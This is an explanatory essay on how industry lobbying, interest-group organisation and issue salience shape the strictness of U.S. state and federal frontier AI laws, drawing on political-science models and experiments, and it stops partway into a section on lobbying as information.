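# How industry lobbying and developer group identity affect the strictness of frontier AI regulation

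## What frontier AI rules can demand, and who wants them stricter or looser

Frontier AI regulation is the branch of law that governs today's most capable general-purpose AI models. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes these models as large systems that learn from vast datasets and are reused across many applications. A developer is a company that trains such models, and its staff are the engineers and researchers who work there. U.S. states acted before Congress. California enacted a frontier law in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. Congress had still passed no federal AI law in October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted.

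The companies bound by these laws try to shape them, and so do people who think the laws are too weak. Much of this effort is lobbying, which means directly trying to influence officials on a law or rule, either on one's own behalf or as a paid representative. Another way to influence the laws is to spend money on elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, for example on advertisements, but may not give money to candidates.

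### The five parts of stringency

Stringency is how much a rule demands. It has five parts: whom the rule covers, what they must do, who enforces it, what the penalties are and when the duties start. Legislators can tighten one part and loosen another without changing the bill's title. The table compares two invented bills, both called the Frontier AI Safety Act.

| Part | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|
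| Coverage | Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million as well |
| Duties | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety plan; report within 72 hours; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Enforcer | The attorney general, and anyone whom a model has harmed | The attorney general alone |
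| Penalties | Up to $1 million for each breach | Up to $10 million for the first breach, $30 million for later ones |
| Start date | Six months after signature | Two years after signature |

Either Bill A or Bill B could fairly be called the stricter one. Bill A covers more companies, applies to them sooner and lets injured people sue, while Bill B imposes more requirements on the companies it covers and penalizes them more heavily.

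Illinois legislators produced two contrasting AI bills in 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), now law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and pay for yearly audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill (SB 3444), would shield developers from liability for catastrophes.

Frontier AI rules usually determine which companies they cover by computing power, revenue or both. California's law, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained such a model and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar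 year. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a federal draft with the same revenue threshold would cover. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a huge model but sells little would be covered under a compute test but not under a revenue test. New York first defined large developers by compute and then switched to California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wider coverage can also make a rule looser. SB 3444 applies to any model above 10²⁶ operations or above $100 million in compute cost, but it protects the covered companies from lawsuits.

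Frontier AI rules range from requiring developers to document their safety practices to requiring them to get permission. California's SB 53, one of the lighter laws, requires large developers to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, under ten headings, how they assess and contain catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property because a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, but they break the law if they depart from their framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and, according to Davis Wright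 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), within 72 hours in Illinois. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, in which an outsider checks what the company says about itself. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that supports the Illinois law, concedes that the audit is modest. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its published framework, not whether the safeguards are good enough. The commentary also points out that a vague framework would be hard to audit meaningfully.

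A licence would go further by requiring a company to get official permission before building or releasing a model. None of the three states requires one, though Illinois comes closest. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because no official has to decide whether the model is safe. Proposals in Washington come closer to giving the government a veto. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Senate negotiators debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer takes reasonable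 steps to prevent harm. They also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a decision companies could contest in federal court. This power would differ from a licence because developers could release a model without permission unless the government intervened.

Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it occurs, and legislators can make them stricter or looser. SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in damage, if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says this sets the bar very low because intent is so hard to prove where AI is involved. A rival bill, SB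 3261, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

Whether these duties have any effect in practice depends on who enforces them. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees who work on these risks sue an employer that retaliates against them for speaking up, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and officials there could use it to tighten or soften the law without another vote. Anthropic's draft federal bill would give its enforcer a narrow role. Only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could suspend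 a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and the text forbids every other federal agency to do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class and far less for the biggest. Illinois and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The June 2026 federal draft also used $1 million, but per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. A month-long breach could then cost $30 million.

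A late start date can greatly weaken a rule. Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but it doesn't require safety frameworks and audits until January 2028. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments added this one-year delay after requests from a state agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but it does not attribute the delay to any one of them. Some rules also have an end date. The transparency and audit duties in the June federal draft would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

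Delay matters more because Congress may act in the meantime. Preemption is a federal law's power to displace state laws, and it can undo all five parts of a state rule. Its effect on stringency depends on what Congress puts in place of the displaced law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but it would also have required audits every six months, twice as often as Illinois does. "Floor" preemption displaces only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, to use floor preemption. States hold a similar power over their own cities, and both California and Illinois have used it to bar local frontier AI rules.

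### Who takes part

Frontier developers have the most at stake and know the most about the models, but they do not always agree on regulation. In Illinois, OpenAI backed the liability shield in SB 3444, which would reduce its legal exposure, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. A few months later, in the same session, both companies endorsed SB 315, which added to developers' duties, including audits. The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed that bill.

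In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". By October it was circulating a federal draft that would override certain state laws, including California's. The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company's stance on a particular clause is therefore a better guide than a label such as "pro-regulation". Staff do not always side with their employer either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, in part because, he said, the people who build AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

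Investors include venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and shareholders of large listed companies. They seldom have to comply with a frontier rule themselves, but they lose money if it lowers the value of what they own. Ya Libnan reported that AI-related stocks fell worldwide in September 2026 after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace of development. The fall suggests why investors follow the subject closely, but it doesn't show how much a disclosure law would cost them, because a call to slow the whole technology is far more drastic.

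Start-ups mostly fall below the thresholds, as do open-source programmers, who publish software, and sometimes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), for others to use and alter. California's definition depends on the computing power that a company has itself used or plans to use, so a small firm that adapts somebody else's large model appears to escape it. The state's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. This gives start-ups a reason to contest rules that do not yet bind them. Jeremy Kudon, who speaks for a start-up group, objected to Illinois's audit requirement although only large developers would face it. He complained in Capitol News Illinois that three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first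 year. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had been urging legislators towards such a "de facto" national standard. Uniform rules are cheaper to follow, and they also hold back any state that wants to go further.

Safety organisations campaign for rules against catastrophic risks from AI. Two of them, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 together with the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Foundations and individual donors pay for much of this work. These groups are also small and organised, and when they ask for an amendment they are lobbying, just as a company would be. They do not always get what they ask for. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained that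 the June federal draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Other civil-society groups involved in the debate over frontier rules work on labour, consumer protection or civil rights. The union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge challenged the preemption clause in the June draft, which two technology trade associations supported. Some business people want more regulation than the trade associations do. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for compulsory incident reports, AI liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

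Officials write, sign and enforce the rules, and they have their own aims. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. President Trump said that existing authorities were adequate. Some disputes among officials have little to do with AI. After the November elections, incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take business from their own committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

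Voters are by far the largest group, though most will never read a frontier bill. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong support for regulation in all seven countries they surveyed, and 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little. American law is milder than voters seem to want. The three state laws rely on safety plans that the companies write, two of the three require no outside audit, and New York's legislators cut the penalties in their law by nine-tenths before it took effect. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because a person who tells a pollster that AI needs regulation has not chosen between a revenue threshold and a compute threshold, or between an audit and a licence. The gap alone does not prove that industry pressure caused it. Officials may also doubt that stricter rules would work,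 fear losing ground to China, or know that voters who favour regulation do not necessarily base their vote on it.

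## How a small, committed group can outweigh a larger public

Most Americans tell pollsters that government should do more about AI, but a legislator who ignores them runs little risk unless some of them will vote, donate or campaign over it. Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from their answers to pollsters. When an issue has low salience for the majority, they can lose to an intense minority, a smaller group whose members are far more likely to vote, donate or campaign over the issue.

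A small, committed group can get its way by persuading officials or the public, or by putting pressure on officials. Pressure changes what an official stands to lose, so it works even if nobody changes their mind about the rule. Outsiders find it hard to tell pressure from persuasion, because politicians who give in to pressure seldom admit it.

### Free-riding and concentrated stakes

Both routes take money and time, which somebody has to supply. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group usually won't act together to pursue a common interest, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Many social scientists at the time assumed that they would.

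The dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), which restates the theory, gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on an imported crop. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who paid no dues to the lobby. One farmer's dues are also very unlikely to decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes that others will pay, which economists call free-riding. If every farmer does this, the lobby never forms and they are all worse off.

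Members of a small group have more reason to fund lobbying because each receives a larger share of what it wins. Each of ten identical firms would receive a tenth of the gain, compared with a millionth for each of a million people. OpenStax's *Special interest politics*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical pollution rule that would cost ten companies $8 million each and bring every American about $10 of benefit. The total benefits, roughly $3.4 billion, far exceed the $80 million cost. But suppose a $5 million lobbying campaign would be sure to block the rule. Any one of the companies would come out $3 million ahead by paying for the whole campaign, while hardly any citizen would give up an evening to protect a $10 benefit.

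The member with the most at stake pays, and the others enjoy the result for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He cited the political scientist V. O. Key's observation that in almost half of trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50% of the cost. Many associations were also small, and 153 of the 421 in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members.

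Large groups can organise too, but they need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals and help defending against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Unions made membership a condition of employment. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lacked such incentives, and they mostly lacked strong organisations too.

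Frontier developers fit the small-group case well. Few companies are large enough to face the heavier duties, and each can pay for its own lobbyists whatever the others do. The technology industry as a whole, with its thousands of start-ups, is more like a large group. Olson held that business in general has the same trouble organising as other large groups, and that the national federations claiming to speak for all of it had no more power than the big unions or organised doctors.

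Olson's theory does not easily explain AI safety organisations. Their supporters gain no more than anybody else from a safer model, so a self-interested person would leave the work to others. Olson wrote that the theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious groups. But a wealthy donor, like a large company, can care enough about the result to pay for it alone, even if others free-ride. Both sides of the argument over frontier AI therefore depend on a few large funders, although the safety donors are not protecting their own revenue from regulation.

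### Who pays and who benefits

Olson's theory explains which groups organise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used a similar idea to classify the conflicts that follow, according to whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into regulatory agencies in the late 1970s to test economists' theories of how agencies behave, chiefly the theory that industries capture their regulators, which he thought misguided. The resulting book, published in 1980, ends with his classification.

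| | Many bear the costs | A few bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Many benefit** | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise | Entrepreneurial politics: opponents organise, and somebody must rouse the public |
| **A few benefit** | Client politics: beneficiaries organise and hardly anyone resists | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other |

The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would be an example of client politics, because a few developers would gain a great deal and the burden would fall on future victims of an AI disaster. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, notes that future victims of gun violence are poorly organised because they don't yet know who they are. The same is true of future victims of an AI disaster. A safety law such as California's SB 53 is an example of entrepreneurial politics, because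 a few companies bear the burden and almost everyone shares in the protection. The "entrepreneur" is a legislator or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who would not have organised by themselves.

Developers do not always win such contests. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* says that entrepreneurial politics was unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994, and that Wilson's scheme counters the cynical view that special interests always win.

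*Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues against classifying political conflicts by how costs and benefits are spread, because that spread is itself a result of politics, since whoever writes the bill decides who bears the costs. The chapter instead sorts conflicts by which side is effectively organised, meaning that it knows its interests, has a practical programme, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. Passion alone isn't enough. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 had plenty of it but, according to the chapter, had no effect on policy because they never agreed on demands.

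An AI safety law is entrepreneurial politics when classified by its costs and benefits. But it looks more like interest-group politics when classified by how organised each side is, because Encode, Secure AI Project and other funded groups campaign for such laws and can draft their own amendments. If the second classification is right, one-sided victories for developers should be rarer.

A single law can involve several kinds of politics between its introduction and later amendments. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, noted that Wilson classified policy changes by whether they spread or concentrate costs and benefits. A campaigner may need public attention to get a safety bill introduced, while a later amendment that lowers its penalties benefits a few companies and attracts hardly any notice. According to *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*,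 however, the typology is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes. It is more useful for identifying who will take part in a dispute than for predicting who will win.

### Why business prefers quiet issues

Sometimes a group wins because its potential opponents never hear of the issue. *Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers lead to layoffs and upset bargains between workers and managers, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules that govern them. Parties and legislatures largely stay away too, which leaves organised managers to write the rules.

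*Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes Culpepper's conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His explanation has more to do with knowledge than money, and he did not find that campaign donations were the source of managers' influence. *Quiet politics* (2011) reproduces a passage in which he says managers' main weapons are a strong lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise, and that their rivals have nothing comparable as long as voters take little interest.

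Firms' expertise gives them influence partly through government procedure. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, observes that governments often hand technical questions to expert committees, and that firms appoint or employ many of the experts. Frontier AI lends itself to similar deference because officials may have to ask the companies which models a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover in two years, or how long a useful audit takes. Even accurate answers can favour the rule that suits the companies.

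Low public attention also helps groups other than companies. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Danish trade unions and employers jointly kept labour negotiations out of public view. This lasted until the media and critics inside the unions exposed who would lose from the deals, and members rejected some of them. A safety organisation uses the same advantage when it negotiates an amendment privately with a legislator.

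Evidence from other fields mostly supports Culpepper's rule. Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation, took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But the issues that unite all of business are often conspicuous, so the Chamber's record is weak evidence about a clause that concerns a handful of companies. In Switzerland, the collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001 and the news of its managers' pay turned executive pay from an obscure subject into a popular cause. In a 2013 referendum, 67.9% of voters approved a proposal on executive pay that business had opposed.

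But business can win even when the public is paying attention. Swiss companies helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by warning that it would drive away investment. German banks deliberately drew attention to European rules on how much capital they must hold. They argued that strict rules would cut lending to small firms, won over other businesses and unions, and got the rules loosened. In both cases business managed to present its own interest as everybody's. British companies tried something similar when they warned about the economic risks of leaving the European Union, but they failed, partly because hostile newspapers and politicians dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear".

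These case studies can't show how many voters must care before business loses its advantage. They suggest that the outcomes of highly public disputes are less predictable, and that business does better in these disputes when it is united. Culpepper also argues that deference to experts weakens once business people disagree. This matters for frontier AI because OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444.

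### One vote for many issues

Elections don't always protect the majority's view on an issue, because each voter has only one vote with which to judge a politician on taxes, health care, immigration and everything else. Somebody who favours strict AI rules may still vote for a candidate who opposes them. How much the issue matters to the candidate depends on how many people would change their vote over it.

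In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 60,000 favour a strict AI rule, 30,000 oppose it and 10,000 have no view. Only 1% of the supporters will choose a candidate based on this issue, compared with 10% of the opponents. Among the people whose vote depends on the issue, a politician who backs the rule therefore pleases 600 and angers 3,000, even though supporters outnumber opponents two to one overall.

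The majority matches the smaller group's 3,000 votes when 5% of its 60,000 members vote on the issue. Winning over more people without making them care more adds few votes. If all 10,000 undecided voters joined the supporters and 1% of them voted on the issue, the supporters would gain 100 votes.

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, modeled this situation and tested the model on American senators. They started from a Senate vote in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Polls found that about 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, yet an amendment to require them failed. Senate procedure helped the minority, because the amendment got 54 votes but needed 60.

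In the model, a politician serves a two-period term, votes for or against a regulation in each period, and faces an election at the end of the second. Most voters hardly care about the regulation, while one minority strongly supports it and another strongly opposes it. To keep the mathematics simple, Bouton and colleagues set the intensity of the majority's preference to zero.

Each minority's strength is its size multiplied by its intensity. Call these n₁ and α₁ for the stronger minority, and n₂ and α₂ for the weaker. If the politician votes with the stronger minority, her chance of re-election rises by

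γ × χ × (n₁α₁ − n₂α₂).

Here χ is the probability that a voter knows how the politician voted. The last factor, γ, converts support into a chance of winning, and it is larger when her general popularity depends less on luck. In the model, voters know more about recent events, so χ is higher in the second period than in the first.

She also has her own opinions, or a party line to follow, and dislikes voting against them. Suppose each such vote bothers her as much as losing two percentage points of her chance of re-election, and offending the minority lowers that chance by one point early in the term and three points late. She will follow her own view at first and switch to the minority's as the election approaches. If the minority is much weaker, so that offending it lowers her chance by half a point early and one and a half late, she never gives in. If it is much stronger, so that the losses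 are five points and fifteen, she votes with it throughout.

A politician therefore switches positions only when the minority is neither too small nor too large. She doesn't switch when she already agrees with the minority, or when two opposed minorities are equally strong, because the bracket in the formula is then zero. She also doesn't switch when she is retiring or holds a safe seat, since her own views then outweigh any electoral gain.

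### The test on American senators

U.S. senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so only some senators are close to an election at any given vote. Bouton and colleagues compared those senators with the rest. They also compared each senator's votes near an election with the same senator's votes at other times. The second comparison guards against the possibility that particular senators happened to be near re-election whenever a gun bill came up.

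The votes came from lists kept by campaign groups: 15 votes on guns between 1994 and 2012, 397 on the environment between 1971 and 2012, and 51 on reproductive rights between 1997 and 2012. The three issues differ in which side had a committed minority. Gun owners formed a strong minority against regulation, and the National Rifle Association gave them organisation and a sense of shared identity. Environmentalists formed a strong minority in favour of regulation and faced no equally devoted opponents. Abortion had committed groups of similar size on both sides.

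Democratic senators in the last two years of their terms were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights than Democratic senators further from an election. When Bouton and colleagues compared each senator's votes only with that senator's other votes, the difference was about 10 points. Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast 11 votes on guns and sided with gun owners once, in 2008, the only time he voted on guns within two years of re-election. Republicans already voted with gun owners and did not change as elections approached.

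On the environment, the parties' roles were reversed and the effect was much smaller. Republicans became 1.7 to 2.2 points more likely to support environmental rules near an election in comparisons between senators, and 1.3 to 1.4 points more likely in comparisons of each senator over time. On reproductive rights, neither party's senators changed significantly.

Bouton and colleagues found the shifts among senators seeking re-election, but not among those who were retiring or had safe seats, which they defined as a previous win by more than about 42 points. They estimated the size of each minority from gun magazine subscriptions and membership of environmental organisations. The shifts were clearest in states where the minority was medium-sized, as the model predicts.

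In a Senate with 50 Democrats, a 10-point effect would change one or two votes, because about 17 of them are near an election at any time. That can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. Party mattered far more, since Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights.

Some of the supporting evidence is thin. The gun results rest on 15 votes, and several of the estimates that compare different senators are statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Of the 83 senators in the gun data, only 14 were ever classed as retiring and 14 as having a safe seat, so the study could have missed a real shift in these groups. The agreement between several separate predictions is more convincing than any one of them. The study may also understate the minority's total power, because a senator who votes as gun owners want throughout the term shows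 no change before an election.

The results can be applied to AI regulation, but with some caution. Members of the House of Representatives face election every two years, so they have little time when they can ignore voters, while the staff of a regulatory agency never face election. Officials also decide much of how strict a rule is during drafting and amendment, before the kind of recorded votes that Bouton and colleagues studied.

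### What developers can use instead of votes

There are very few developers compared with gun owners. If 500 voters in the earlier example district of 100,000 worked for frontier AI companies, and all of them voted on the issue, they would still be outnumbered by the 600 unusually committed supporters of the strict rule. Most districts have no such workforce, and employees of AI companies do not all agree with their employers.

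A group this small has to make up for its numbers with money, allies or expertise. It can use money to buy advertisements, often about subjects other than AI, that reach other voters. Allies can supply the votes and sympathetic stories that a large company lacks. A start-up founder who fears paperwork attracts more sympathy as a witness than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Expertise brings the deference that Culpepper describes. Large companies may also threaten to invest elsewhere, and officials who worry about jobs may respond to that possibility before anyone mentions it.

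Neither Culpepper nor Bouton and colleagues show that money can replace votes. Culpepper traced managers' influence to sources other than money. Bouton and colleagues chose issues that attracted little lobbying money. Lobbying spending on gun regulation, for example, was about 2% of that on finance or health. Developers can spend far more than gun groups did, and the 2026 midterm elections provide a more direct test of what such spending achieves.

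Heavy election spending may be a sign of weakness. A company that can settle a rule quietly with a few officials doesn't need to pay for television advertisements about it. By Culpepper's reasoning, companies turn to public campaigns once an issue is too prominent for quiet lobbying. But the spending could also be a precaution or a warning to legislators in other states, so its size alone doesn't show whether a company is weak.

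*Assessing the Lay of the Land* notes, however, that politicians sometimes look after unorganised voters because they fear what those voters might do later. This only works if voters could become angry and trace the harm to a particular decision. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be hard to overlook, but few voters could connect it to an amendment to an auditing clause three years earlier.

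### Persuasion by a consistent minority

The argument so far doesn't require anyone to change their opinion. Social psychologists have studied how a minority with no votes or money to offer can change opinions. In the best-known experiment, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed groups of six people 36 blue slides of varying brightness and asked them to name the colour aloud (*Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task*, 1969). Two people in each group were working for the experimenters.

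When these two called every slide green, the four genuine participants said "green" in 8.42% of their answers. When the two called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure fell to 1.25%. In control groups, where nobody was acting, it was 0.25%. About a third of the participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once. When the experimenters later asked people to judge ambiguous blue-green shades, those who had heard the consistent pair were more likely than the controls to call them green. This suggests that some had changed how they judged colours and were not merely avoiding an argument.

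Consistency made a large relative difference, but participants still disagreed with the minority in more than nine answers out of ten. The two actors also made up a third of the group, a far larger share than developers have of any electorate. Participants had nothing to lose by being wrong about a slide, whereas legislators can call opposing witnesses and know that a lobbyist has an interest.

The experiment gives a reason to watch whether developers keep to one message. It does not show what happens when two companies disagree, because the inconsistent actors changed their own answers from slide to slide. A closer parallel would be a company that publicly supports a duty but privately asks legislators to remove it, or one whose position changes with each new bill.

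Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established habit. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not, then moved on to new partners. Soon the whole group used the same name.

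The experimenters then added people who always typed a different name. These newcomers made up about 15% to 35% of each group. Most of the group adopted the new name when the newcomers' share was about 25% or more, but the old name survived when it was lower. In one case, a single additional person made the difference.

The 25% figure that campaigners like to cite is not an estimate of how many people it takes to change a law. Players in the naming game wanted to match their partners and did not care which name won, so a player who kept meeting the new name had good reason to adopt it. A developer who would have to pay for audits does not stop objecting because audits have become popular, and a safety campaigner who fears a catastrophe does not give up because the public has lost interest. The game also had no committed group defending the old name, while both sides in the fight over frontier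 AI are organised.

Laws also change differently from naming conventions, which spread from pair to pair until nearly everybody uses the same name. A bill needs a majority in each chamber of a legislature and usually a signature, and a committee chair can stop it regardless of public opinion. Centola and colleagues expected the threshold to vary with the setting. In their model, it depends partly on how many past encounters people remember when they choose a name.

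Persuasion probably matters more in small groups than in the electorate. A few company researchers could easily make up a quarter of an expert committee, and the other members might want to agree on terms such as "frontier model" or "critical incident" simply to reach agreement. Choosing such terms is more like the naming game than voting on penalties is. No experiment described here tested such a committee, so this is a guess.

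### Conditions to check in real cases

The theories predict that developers will loosen a rule most easily when the conditions below hold. The same conditions should also help safety organisations that want a stricter rule. If either side often won without these conditions, that would be evidence against the theories.

- The costs or benefits of the rule fall on a few parties, and at least one of them has enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone.
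- No organised group of similar strength takes the other side.
- Few voters choose candidates on the issue, and journalists seldom cover it.
- The elected officials who decide want another term, face voters soon and could lose.
- The group can make up for its small numbers with money, with allies who have votes, or with investment that it could move elsewhere.
- Officials need technical knowledge that they cannot easily get from anyone else.
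- The group's most powerful members want the same change to the rule.
- The group keeps to the same argument over time, and officials who accept it hold to that view after the pressure has gone, for instance once they have decided to retire. Where they do, persuasion is a better explanation than fear of losing an election.

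## How lobbying changes the strictness of a rule

A company that wants a looser rule has to get officials to write one. Its lobbyists can offer officials support in return, tell them things they don't know, or do some of their work for them. Researchers call these three accounts of lobbying "exchange", "information" and "subsidy". All three can apply to the same meeting, but they have different implications for whom a lobbyist should visit and how much a large budget helps.

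### Exchange

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, built the best-known model of exchange to explain trade policy. In the model, organised industries bid for protection by telling the government how much campaign support it would receive under each possible policy. The government wants the contributions but also cares about voters' welfare, so it chooses the policy that maximises

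C + aW.

C is total contributions, and W is the welfare of everyone in the country, including the industry's owners. The weight a measures how much the government values welfare compared with contributions.

The same reasoning works for a frontier AI rule. Suppose that stringency is a single number, s, although real rules can be strict in one part and loose in another. The public gains bs from the rule, so each extra step of strictness brings the same benefit, b. Developers pay s²/2, so each step costs them more than the last. Total welfare is then

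W = bs − s²/2.

It is highest at s = b, where one more step would cost developers as much as it benefits the public.

Now suppose that developers organise and the public does not. Developers will pay for a looser rule as long as it saves them more than the price, and the government will sell as long as the price covers its loss. They end up with the rule that maximises their combined payoff,

−s²/2 + a(bs − s²/2),

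which is s = ab/(a + 1). Developers' costs now count twice, once in their offer and once as part of welfare, while the public's benefit counts only once.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 10 and a = 1. Lobbying lowers the rule's strictness from 10 to 5, which reduces developers' cost from 50 to 12.5 and the public's benefit from 100 to 50. Total welfare falls from 50 to 37.5, so developers have to contribute 12.5 to make up for the government's loss, which still leaves them 25 better off. They don't seek an even looser rule because the extra contribution for each further cut would exceed the savings.

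If a safety organisation then forms and lobbies on behalf of half the public benefit, the rule rises to 7.5. If no developers lobbied, the same organisation would push it to 15, which is stricter than is best for society, because the organisation ignores developers' costs. Total welfare would then be 37.5, as low as when only developers lobby.

Competition also makes lobbying more expensive. If each side's offers rise and fall exactly with its own gains, developers facing the safety organisation pay about 28, more than twice what they paid before, for a rule they like less. They pay because the rule would be 15 if they didn't.

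The size of a contribution doesn't show how far it moved the rule, either. In the table below, b is still 10 and only developers lobby. Without lobbying, the rule would be 10 in every row.

| Weight on welfare (a) | Rule after lobbying | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

A government that cares little about the public gives up almost the whole rule in return for 4.1, while one that cares a great deal makes a small concession for the same sum.

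Goldberg and Maggi, in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, compared the model with American trade protection in 1983 and found that the pattern fitted its basic predictions. The model is harder to apply to AI safety rules because nobody knows the value of b for a frontier AI rule, whereas a steelmaker can estimate what a tariff is worth. Developers can therefore also loosen the rule by convincing officials that b is small.

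### Information

Officials often depend on developers' expertise to judge what a rule would cost and how much harm it would prevent. In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) review models in which interest groups pass expertise to policymakers who have little of their own. They warn that an agency short of expertise or staff may in effect hand its rule-making back to the industry.

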